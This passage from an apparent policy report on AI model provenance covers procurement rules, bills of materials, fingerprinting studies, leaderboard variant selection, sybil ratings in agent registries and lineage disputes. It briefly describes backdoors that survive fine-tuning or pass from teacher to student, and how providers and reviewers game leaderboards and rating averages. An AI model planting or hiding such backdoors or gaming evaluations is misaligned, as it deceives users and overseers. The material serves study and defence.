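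The clause distinguishes a fully open model, whose code and training data are public, from an open-weight model, whose weights alone are public. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control requirements on to the makers of fully open models. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that open-weight models get no such exception. The lack of an exception may have limited effect, because contractors pass requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. A contractor that downloads a publisher's weights and runs the model itself passes no requirements on to the publisher.

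Contractors can use supplier attestations and documented due diligence to show compliance, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. These attestations are written assurances, without the hashes that tie a cryptographic attestation to particular files. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that contractors may rely on existing audit or certification materials. These documents show what a supplier promised, but they don't make later changes detectable.

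The requirement to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a language model is more useful for lineage. Users of online services often get no such warning. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public record of what had changed.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. Software companies use it to find which of their products contain a faulty library. The two main formats now cover AI models.

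| | CycloneDX ML-BOM | SPDX AI profile |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for a model | Component of type "machine-learning-model", with a model card | AI package |
| Parent model | List of ancestors in the component's pedigree | "Descendant of" relationship between two packages |
| Training data | Datasets in the model card | "Trained on" relationship |
| Identity of the parent's files | Hashes in the ancestor's entry | Hashes in the parent's package entry |

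Both formats can represent M. In CycloneDX, M's maker lists B and C as ancestors. In SPDX, the maker creates entries for all three models and links M to each parent. The shares of 60% and 40% would have to go in a note or a custom property.

SPDX's "descendant of" relationship could describe either a fine-tune or a distilled student. Like in-toto, SPDX has too few standard labels for inputs. A publisher can sign a bill of materials, but as with other signed records, only a log would reveal that the publisher later signed a different one.

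Official guidance supports the general idea but does not settle these details. Chang and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats models, datasets and other third-party components as part of the supply chain for generative AI. They suggest that a model's bill of materials could record base checkpoints, merges, teachers, reward models (which score another model's answers during training), generators of synthetic data and licences. It could also name anyone who can access or update the model after release. They leave open whether governments should require such a record.

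### What publishers declare on Hugging Face

Publishers on Hugging Face can name a model's parents in a metadata field called base_model. According to *modelDNA*, the field is optional and nobody verifies it. The site had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026.

Horwitz and colleagues found no documented parents for more than 60% of the models in their Model Atlas survey. They had to inspect the largest connected groups in their data by hand to fill in missing values. Hugging Face has organised a drive in which volunteers proposed corrections to other people's metadata. The gap seems to have persisted. Wei and colleagues found a usable statement of derivation for only about 29% of models in February 2026, although the two surveys may have counted differently.

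These figures do not measure concealment. Some models with no declared parent really were trained from scratch, and many others are probably poorly documented experiments, but the empty field looks the same in each case. A completed field can also be too vague to check, as Liu and Tsai's census of quantised models showed. *modelDNA* therefore reports an inconsistency only when the weights contradict a publisher's claim.

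Declared parents are still useful for studying how model families change. Laufer and colleagues analysed the metadata and model cards of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Models in the same family resembled one another more than models from different families did, but siblings tended to be more alike than parents and children, which suggests that fine-tuners change the same things in the same direction. Later generations were more likely to support only English. Their documentation also tended to be worse, with shorter model cards that relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

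Laufer and colleagues found that licences drifted from restrictive commercial terms to both permissive and copyleft ones (copyleft licences require derivatives to stay under the same terms), often in violation of the upstream licence. Suppose A's licence forbids commercial use but B's page lists a permissive licence. M's maker may read only B's page and sell M in good faith. If B's record links to A, software can compare the two licences and warn the maker.

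Some licences allow a child model to carry a different licence, so a change is not always a breach. The study also relies on declared parents, so it cannot show how often licences change between models with no declared relationship. Publishers who want to escape a parent's terms have a reason to leave the parent field empty, so the problem may be worse among those models.

### The Cisco and VAIL study

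In *Models don't have passports*, Chang and colleagues tested whether fingerprints agree with declared ancestry. The researchers, who work for Cisco and VAIL, used each company's own tool on Nemotron, a family of language models that NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA trained some of them from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and others from its own. If fingerprints reflect ancestry, the models trained from Qwen weights should resemble Qwen models most closely.

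Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares models' weights using five measurements, which it combines into an identity score. Chang and colleagues used this score to rank the other models in a catalogue of 184 by their similarity to each Nemotron model. They did not use the kit's comparisons of tokenizers and architecture in the ranking.

VAIL's method measures behaviour instead. It runs a model on fixed input tokens and uses the output scores to approximate the model's calculation as a linear map. The model's fingerprint lists the sizes of the map's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which the map stretches certain directions. VAIL's catalogue had 1,159 models.

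For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues counted the Qwen models among its nearest neighbours, using 15 neighbours for Cisco's method and 100 for VAIL's. They then divided Qwen's average share of the neighbours by its share of the catalogue. Qwen made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue, so 15 neighbours picked at random would include 1.8 Qwen models on average. The Qwen-derived Nemotron models had about 3.1, or 1.74 times as many.

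| Nemotron models | Cisco: number | Cisco: Qwen share of neighbours | VAIL: number | VAIL: Qwen share of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Qwen weights | 22 | 20.9% (1.74 times the base rate) | 27 | 28.1% (1.89 times) |
| From NVIDIA's own weights | 9 | 11.9% (0.99 times) | 10 | 20.4% (1.37 times) |
| From Llama weights | 6 | 0.0% | 9 | 3.9% (0.26 times) |
| All | 37 | 15.3% (1.27 times) | 46 | 21.7% (1.46 times) |

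To estimate the uncertainty, Chang and colleagues recalculated each result 10,000 times with randomly resampled sets of Nemotron models. The 95% interval for the Qwen-derived models was 1.46 to 2.02 under Cisco's method and 1.53 to 2.24 under VAIL's. For all Nemotron models, VAIL's interval was 1.15 to 1.76. Cisco's was 0.99 to 1.56, which narrowly includes the base rate of 1. This weaker result is expected, since 15 of the 37 models in Cisco's sample have no declared Qwen weights and lower the average.

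Results for other families make it less likely that Qwen models are simply close to all models. Under VAIL's method, Google's models had Qwen neighbours at exactly the base rate, and Meta's at 0.15 times that rate. Under Cisco's method, the figures were 0.81 for Google and 0.30 for Meta. Chang and colleagues warn that these families have no declared descent from Qwen's weights, but that this does not prove they are independent of Qwen.

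Chang and colleagues also tested how often chance would reproduce the order of the three groups in the table. They shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times and obtained p-values of 0.00001 for Cisco's method, the lowest possible with that many shuffles, and 0.00002 for VAIL's. Both are probably too low, because the test treats every model as a separate case. Three series, OpenCodeReasoning, OpenMath and OpenReasoning, supply 16 of the 27 Qwen-derived models in VAIL's sample. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that related releases may make the results look more certain than they are.

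The methods disagreed most about models with NVIDIA's own weights, which had extra Qwen neighbours only under VAIL's method. Training data may explain this, since NVIDIA states that it used Qwen models to generate some of its synthetic data. A test of behaviour might detect that influence where a test of weights would not. The disagreement could also arise because the two catalogues contain different models, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

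Chang and colleagues say their findings agree with documented lineage but do not independently reconstruct how NVIDIA trained the models. The study used the documents to group the models, so it did not look for undeclared parents. It also could not establish any single model's ancestry, because the groups' results overlapped. Under VAIL's method, the Qwen share among Qwen-derived models ranged from 0% to 54%, so at least one declared descendant had no Qwen model among its 100 nearest neighbours. For models with NVIDIA's own weights, the Qwen share ranged from 1% to 38%.

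Rules based on the publisher's country can miss a model's foreign ancestry. An agency that bought a Qwen-derived Nemotron model would have an American supplier but a model that began as Alibaba's weights. Whether this matters depends on the rule's purpose. An agency worried that a foreign company could read its data or switch off the service should ask who hosts and updates the model. Alibaba can do neither with a copy that runs on the agency's own computers. An agency worried about hidden flaws in the weights should ask about the model's ancestry and test the model. A sanctions rule can simply name the publisher.

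### Should lineage registers be compulsory?

A compulsory register would require publishers to record a model's direct parents before release. The strongest reason for one is that defects can pass to derivatives. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which planted backdoors survived fine-tuning and further safety training, and others in which a teacher model passed a backdoor to its student. These experiments show that a model from a new publisher may have inherited a backdoor, though not that every flaw survives. If someone found a backdoor in a model, the makers of its descendants could learn of it from the register, even if they had never heard of that model.

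R's uploader can currently leave base_model blank without claiming anything. If the field were compulsory, he would have to name a parent or enter "none" or "unknown", and a dishonest "none" would be a false statement that others could test against the weights.

Making the entry would take little work. B's maker has A's files on his computer when he starts fine-tuning, and software could add their hash to the record automatically. Checking entries takes more work. *modelDNA* needs about two minutes to sample a model with 7 billion weights over an ordinary connection. At that speed, sampling 2.9 million models would take about 11 years on one computer, or 40 days on 100. People would then have to investigate the matches. Even if each model were compared with only one candidate, a false-match rate of 0.1% would flag up to 2,900 unrelated models.

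A more serious objection is that a company may not want rivals to know which base model it chose, or that it trained on another model's outputs. The June draft of GSA's clause exempted source code, weights and trade secrets from disclosure, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and a company could argue that the name of a parent model is a trade secret. In the EU, the detailed documentation goes to the authorities instead of the public.

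A register could keep the parent's name confidential and still make the declaration tamper-evident. The publisher would join the parent's hash to a long random number, hash the result and put this new hash in a public log. The regulator would receive the random number and the parent's name in confidence. Outsiders could not identify the parent by trying the hashes of known models, and the publisher could not change the declared parent later. But C's maker could not search such a register for C's descendants, so a recall would depend on the regulator passing on the warning.

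Industry is already disputing the burdens that US procurement rules could place on open developers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments on its June draft. NVIDIA objected that the draft put duties on publishers of open models who might never see government data. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. ACT (2026) asked GSA to exclude developers of open-source and open-weight models who host no services.

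Each of these companies wants someone else in the chain to be responsible, and each has a point. A student who uploads a fine-tune cannot meet a federal contractor's reporting deadlines, and a platform knows what the student used only if he discloses it. But the draft would have required far more than a parent's name, including political neutrality and reports of security incidents, so objections to those requirements are weak evidence that naming a parent would be too much to ask. The student knows which file he downloaded and can report it more easily than anyone else.

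A register could still discourage small developers if mistakes brought fines. Some would stop publishing or move to sites outside the regulator's reach. Dishonest publishers could do the same, leaving the register with the models that least needed registering. A company also has a reason to write "none" if naming Qwen would lose it a government contract.

A narrower duty looks more defensible. Companies that sell models, or access to them, could record each direct parent's hash in a public log, with the sealed version available for trade secrets. For free uploads, a model hub could make the parent field compulsory, accept "unknown" as an answer and penalise only deliberate lies. Proofs of training would remain voluntary because they are still too expensive for most developers. This duty would not cover models that companies use only internally, and it would not stop a determined liar, but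 it would cover the common case in which a publisher knows the parent and has never had to write it down.

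## Duplicate models on leaderboards, in paid networks and in agent registries

A publisher gains little from listing ten variants of one model on Hugging Face, but extra entries can bring a higher rank or more money on a leaderboard, in a paid competition or in a market that ranks AI agents by their ratings. Researchers have measured this in several places, but they can usually show only that the entries have the same owner, not that they descend from the same model.

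### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Software turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million contests among 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and published only the best score. To count these variants, they collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 Meta variants on the vision leaderboard brought the company's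 total to 43.

This count is evidence of a shared owner. Variants tested before the same release probably also share a base model, but outsiders could not compare their weights. A model's output can also name the wrong company as its maker, especially if the model was trained on another company's outputs.

The shared lineage is certain in one experiment, because the researchers submitted the same checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice, without telling the organisers that the two entries were identical. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. One entry scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

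### The best of ten equal models

Chance is enough to explain the gap between the identical checkpoints. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error of each score is about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average.

A provider who can pick the highest score benefits from this noise. Suppose ten equally good variants receive scores with independent, normally distributed errors. The chance that all ten errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. This equals one half at x = 1.50, where Φ(x) is 0.933, so the median best score is 1.50 standard errors above the true level. The mean is slightly higher, at 1.54, and rises slowly with more variants, to about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

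The gain in points depends on the number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents with known scores, and ignoring ties, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Expected gain, best of 10 | Expected gain, best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 17 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 10 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) projects a similar gain of 10 points for the best of 27 variants with 3,464 votes each. The projected gain is 41 points when a language model judge with a single prompt and configuration replaces the human voters. More votes do not remove the judge's own errors, so a provider can keep exploiting them.

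Luck can inflate the top score on a leaderboard even without duplicate models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studied 14 benchmarks and estimated that luck had raised the leader's score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. Extra variants add to this effect by giving one provider more chances at a lucky score.

### The organisers' reply and the new rules

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, disputes the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It says the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, but Singh and colleagues describe simulating contests and calculating scores from them.

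The two sides disagree mostly because they count different things as gain. LMArena's figure implies a spread of about 5 points between scores, close to what voting noise alone would produce. The larger figures require spreads of about 27 and 65 points, so the variants would have to differ in quality as well. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that defends the leaderboard, argues that only the gain from noise counts as bias, because finding a provider's best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

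That argument is sound for someone choosing a model, but less so for someone comparing companies. Suppose the true scores of one company's variants average 1,200 points, with a standard deviation of 20, and another company's average 1,220. If the first company tests ten variants and publishes the best, that model can be expected to score about 1,231 points. It would really be better than a typical variant from the second company, even though the first company's models are worse on average.

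LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena sells evaluations to AI companies (LMArena, 2026).

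Developers that enter more variants also collect more data. With one variant, Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts submitted to the leaderboard, and with three it collected 19.4%. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show that the model would gain as much on the live leaderboard.

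Arena made an earlier rule change after a listed model differed from the one released to the public. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. They then added the version Meta had released publicly. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April 2026, require a provider that lists a model before its official release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the model if it differs. For open weights, anyone could check this by comparing the public version with a hash logged before the test.

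Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and setting a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. The 2026 rules include neither measure, and providers can still test several variants and receive the results privately. If a model was tested before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

New votes remove the bias only gradually if the old ones remain in the calculation. A lucky lead of 10 points after 3,000 votes falls to 6 points after another 2,000 votes, the number of new votes LMArena originally proposed. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the bias at once.

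A later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, admits only "first-party foundation models". This probably keeps out many fine-tunes by other developers, but a company can still list several models it made from the same base.

### Paid model competitions

A paid competition has to deny rewards to copies, because an entrant can download the leading model as soon as its maker publishes it. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for computing work, ran a competition to train language models. The rules gave priority to earlier entries, as recorded on the blockchain.

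The entrant hashes the model's weights together with his account identifier and writes the hash to the blockchain, where the block's position fixes the time of the entry. He then publishes the weights. Validators, who score the entries, download the weights, recompute the hash and test the model. Including the account identifier stops a rival from claiming the entry by copying a pending hash and getting it recorded first, because the hash will not match the rival's account.

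The validators then compare the models' prediction errors and give the earlier entry a small advantage. If the advantage is 0.5% and the leading model's error is 2.000, a later model must have an error below 1.990 to win.

| Later entry | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 2.000 | Loses |
| Copy with slight further training | 1.995 | Loses |
| Substantially improved copy | 1.980 | Wins |
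| Independent model of equal quality | 2.000 | Loses |

This rule works without fingerprinting models or accusing anyone of copying, but its results don't show a model's lineage or who owns it. A losing entry could be a copy or an independently developed model that arrived late, so payment records alone cannot show how common copying is. Someone can also copy the leader, improve it just enough and take the reward, even if the earlier entrant did most of the work. Lowering the margin makes this easier, while raising it discourages small but genuine improvements.

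Paying only the winner limits the profit from duplicates, since ten copies of a losing model earn nothing. A competition that paid the top ten entries would need to either require a minimum performance margin between every pair of paid entries or test whether they share an ancestor.

### What an agent's registration shows

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It has been live on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, a second stores ratings, and a third is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the first two on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, and the third was not yet in use on these chains.

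A registered identity is a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent. The file lists the addresses of the agent's services, its identities on other chains, the kinds of trust evidence it supports and whether it accepts a particular payment method. None of these fields identifies the agent's model weights. The formal model by Xia and colleagues includes a reference to each agent's underlying AI model but allows the AI model to be opaque.

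Ten registered agents can therefore send every request to the same model, and one agent can switch models without changing its identity. The owner can also sell the token or point it to a new file. Even a perfect registration record would not reveal a shared or switched model, because requests are handled on a server whose activity is not recorded on the blockchain.

Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid file and at least one declared service. Zhang and colleagues report that blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026.

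Many registrations look like duplicates. Among 98,702 agents with a usable description, Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 distinct texts, and the 50 most common covered 77.3% of the agents, which shows that people reused templates. Matching descriptions don't establish that two agents run the same model, and comparing descriptions would miss agents that share a model but are described differently.

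Ownership is also hard to interpret. The top 1% of wallets on Ethereum own 58.5% of its registered agents, but some large accounts register agents for other people. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

### False reviews at a fraction of a cent

The rating registry bars an agent's registered owner and operators from rating it. Anyone else can leave a rating without proving that they used the agent, so an owner can evade the rule by opening a new wallet. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on the three chains came with no evidence of a payment or task.

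Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing each reviewer's wallet to the account that first sent it money, then tracing that account the same way, including across blockchains. They grouped wallets that led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
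| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers produced nearly all the ratings. But a shared source of money does not prove that one person controls the wallets. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funding sources, but an exchange that pays many customers from one ordinary account could still create the same pattern. They also found other signs of coordination, such as reviewers who moved through long lists of agents using the same scores and labels. The percentages are therefore good evidence of widespread coordination, but not confirmed counts of false reviewers. They also don't show which models the reviewers or agents used.

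A cheap false review can greatly change an agent's average rating, because the registry's summary averages the ratings and accepts values far outside any normal scale. An attacker can move an average of m over n ratings to a target τ by submitting one rating of (n + 1)τ − nm. If an agent has nine ratings that average 60, a single rating of 360 raises the average to 90.

Capping ratings at 100 would force the attacker in this example to submit 27 top ratings, which would cost only about seven cents on Base. In practice, the median agent on each chain needed one more top rating to reach an average of 90. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of one rating.

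Flagged reviews sometimes lowered scores. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain.

Xiong and colleagues recommend medians, fixed scales, proof of a transaction and a limit on the influence of each funding group, but they did not test these changes. Even a perfect limit per owner would not show which models the agents run. The third registry could help, since the standard allows checks by trusted hardware, which could in principle attest to an agent's model.

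### Panels of models that share mistakes

When AI models act as judges or voters, duplicates cause harm because they share errors, regardless of who owns them. A parent and its derivative often make the same mistakes, as the multiple-choice test described earlier showed.

Models with different ancestry can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's data, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures.

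The loss can be large even without exact copies. Suppose each judge on a panel is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose also that all the judges give the same answer, right or wrong, on a random half of the questions and err independently on the other half.

| Majority of | Error rate, independent judges | Error rate, half the answers shared | Error rate, exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 judges | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
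| 9 judges | 2.0% | 11.0% | 20% |

Adding more judges of this kind cannot bring the error rate below 10%, because they are all wrong on the same fifth of the shared half. Anyone assembling a panel should therefore both check the judges' ancestry and measure their errors on questions with known answers. Lineage is useful for excluding obvious duplicates and for new models without a track record.

### FoolsGold and similarity in shared training

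An older defence against duplicates comes from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. Each participant sends its changes to the model to a central server, which averages them and returns an updated model. An attacker who controls many false participants can push the average towards a mistake the attacker has chosen.

FoolsGold reduces the weight of participants whose changes resemble one another. The server adds up each participant's changes over all rounds and computes the cosine between every pair of totals (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023, *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*). If two false participants have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and an honest participant has a similarity of 0.60 to both, FoolsGold reduces the weight of the false participants more.

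1. To protect the honest participant, the server multiplies its similarity by the ratio of its highest similarity to that of the false participant. This gives 0.60 × 0.60/0.98, or about 0.37.
2. Each participant's score is one minus its highest remaining similarity, which is 0.63 for the honest participant and 0.02 for each false one.
3. The server rescales the scores so that the highest is 1. The false participants now have about 0.03 each.
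4. A final adjustment favours high scores further before the server converts them into shares of the average.

The method cannot identify lineage, because all participants start each round from the same model. It looks for similar changes to that model, on the assumption that false participants with a common goal will make them. It can therefore give less weight to honest participants who have similar data, and may miss an attacker who makes the false participants' changes look different.

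Computation is another limit, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants. With 10,000 participants, the server must compare about 50 million pairs. Werthenbach and Pouwelse also found that FoolsGold protects poorly against targeted attacks when there is no central server and participants exchange models only with their neighbours. An attacker can then spread false participants across the network so that few honest participants have several of them as neighbours.

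Their successor, SybilWall, passes information about models beyond immediate neighbours, so each participant has more to compare. In experiments on four datasets, attackers with many false participants had less success than those with fewer, though a single malicious participant could still do damage.

### Tests on real and simulated duplicates

Tests on live systems show how well a defence works against real entrants, but the testers rarely know which entries are duplicates, unlike in simulations, where they create the duplicates themselves.

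| Defence | Tested on | Duplicates known? |
|---|---|---|
| New votes after release | Live leaderboard, and simulations based on its votes | Only in simulations |
| Advantage for earlier entries | Live paid competition | No |
| Grouping reviewers by first funder | Real ratings on three blockchains | No |
| FoolsGold and SybilWall | Standard datasets with simulated attackers | Yes |
| Clone-robust weighting | Simulated news feed | Yes |
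| AgentValve's limits on trust | Network built from Ethereum transactions, with simulated attackers | Yes |
| Fingerprints | Public models with documented parents | Yes, but most were not posing as independent |

Independent testers could build on Cohere's use of two identical checkpoints. With the operator's consent, they could secretly enter known copies and lightly altered variants in a live system, then count how many its defences catch. About 35 such entries would be enough to estimate a detection rate near 90% to within ten percentage points. The testers should also enter unrelated models to measure false alarms, because a system that flags every entry would catch every copy.

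## Disputes over where a model came from

In a public dispute over a model's origin, the accuser often has only a few days' work as evidence, the accused company holds the training records, and nobody is obliged to decide who is right. Seven cases since 2024 show what it takes to settle these disputes, though two of them remain open.

### Two early cases that volunteers settled

In June 2024, volunteers showed that Llama3-V, a model from Stanford that works with images and text, was largely a copy of an existing model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. One of their tests used oracle bone inscriptions, an early form of Chinese writing. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) recounts that the testers used rare inscriptions as questions and the matching modern characters as answers. Few models could learn such pairs by chance, so the inscriptions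 worked much like planted keys.

Three months later, the makers of Reflection 70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tune. Volunteers compared its weights with those of other models, and according to *modelDNA* the claims did not hold up. In both cases, the check depended on someone with the right skills happening to have time for it.

A lineage ledger would have helped more with Reflection 70B than with Llama3-V. Reflection 70B's makers presented it as a fine-tune, so if its entry had included the parent's hash, everyone would have known which files to compare. For Llama3-V, an earlier entry for MiniCPM could have shown which model came first, but the copier could still have chosen not to name MiniCPM as a parent.

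### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the 72 billion weights of Pangu Pro MoE. The model is a mixture of experts, which contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying the weights of an ordinary model into a larger mixture of experts and continuing training.

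The main evidence came from standard-deviation curves, which summarise the spread of the weights in each layer. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculated these curves for four types of attention matrix. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found close matches for derivatives with documented parents, including Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller model.

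The group later added more comparisons, which survive in *LLM-Fingerprint* (sweetsky123, 2025), a re-upload of its files. Pangu's attention layers have bias terms (constants added to a layer's results) that follow almost the same pattern as Qwen2.5-14B's. Early Qwen generations used these terms, but most other open models had dropped them. The group also said that people claiming to work on Pangu had confirmed the accusation, but conceded that it could not verify who they were.

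Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*, 2025). Huawei's code did contain an Alibaba copyright notice. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (Zhang, 2025) reports the lab's reply that it followed open-source licences and clearly marked borrowed code. This is a reasonable answer about the code, since a company can reuse another's software and still train its own weights.

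Critics on Chinese developer forums objected, with some justification, that standard deviations are too crude to establish copying. Yoon and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.9 within the Qwen family, so 0.927 is less exceptional than the range for most pairs suggests. Each curve also has only one value per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so there are fewer independent points of comparison than layers.

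Similar training data could account for some of the resemblance. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two sets of random starting weights, using two datasets. Models with different starting weights had no significant match between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. But their attention matrices had some patterns in common, which Zhang and Goldstein suggest can come from shared data. Most of the evidence against Huawei comes from attention matrices, although Yoon and colleagues also found similar patterns in Pangu's other layers.

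However, the method does well on models of known origin. Zhang and Goldstein report that it classified 99.6% of cases correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting derived models. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 99.2% of related ones. But they note that the benchmark lacks upscaled models, so these figures may be a poor guide to the method's accuracy on an upcycled model.

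### Could a better test settle the Pangu case?

Zhang and Goldstein's own test produces a p-value and works even if the copier has changed the tokenizer. That matters here because Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's. The test takes the tokens that two models share and finds the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. It then measures how closely this rotation resembles a simple reordering of the positions in each embedding. For embeddings of length n and a match of strength c, the p-value is roughly

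p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2).

A perfect match has c = n, and the factor n! accounts for the possible reorderings. With n = 896, the result is significant only when c exceeds about 102.

To test this, Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a different tokenizer, erased its embeddings and continued training. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the test did not detect the relationship. After 3.28 billion tokens, c had risen to 179.6, giving a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. This p-value depends on the assumption that unrelated models are aligned at random, but it is small enough to leave a lot of room for error in that assumption.

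Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a wider comparison of 25 models and still list it as a model of "unclear origin". They say their method can provide evidence of copying but is not meant for direct accusations.

The dispute stayed open largely for non-statistical reasons. Anyone could download both models, but no neutral body took up the case. The accusers remained anonymous, and their original repository disappeared from GitHub. Alibaba, which perhaps had the most interest in an answer, had not commented by 7 July. Press accounts of Huawei's reply mention no training logs or early checkpoints. Digitimes later reported that the departure of the Huawei lab's head had revived scrutiny of the accusation.

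Hashes of checkpoints, logged throughout training, would have been far more useful than a log entry that read "trained from scratch", which would only have repeated the denial in permanent form. With those hashes, Huawei could have released an early checkpoint and shown that it existed before the dispute. If that checkpoint did not resemble Qwen, and later ones developed from it step by step, the accusation would have been hard to maintain. The log could also have held a hash of the accusers' paper, so that readers of a re-uploaded copy could check that nobody had altered it.

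### Two accusations in South Korea's model contest

South Korea's government runs a contest to develop fully domestic foundation models, which The Investor describes as "trained from scratch". Shortly before the first-round results came out on 15 January 2026, two of the five teams faced accusations of using weights from Chinese models.

| | Upstage | Naver Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Solar Open 100B | HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B |
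| Alleged source | Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air | Vision encoder of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |
| Weights compared | LayerNorm weights | Vision encoder |
| Cosine similarity | 96.8% in some sections | 99.51% |
| Reply | Denied copying and disclosed training records | Admitted using the encoder |
| First-round result | Advanced | Eliminated |

Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Psionic AI, made the accusation against Upstage on 1 January. His 96.8% similarity figure covered only LayerNorm weights, which rescale the values that pass through each layer. These weights are usually positive and of similar size, so their cosine similarity is high even between unrelated models.

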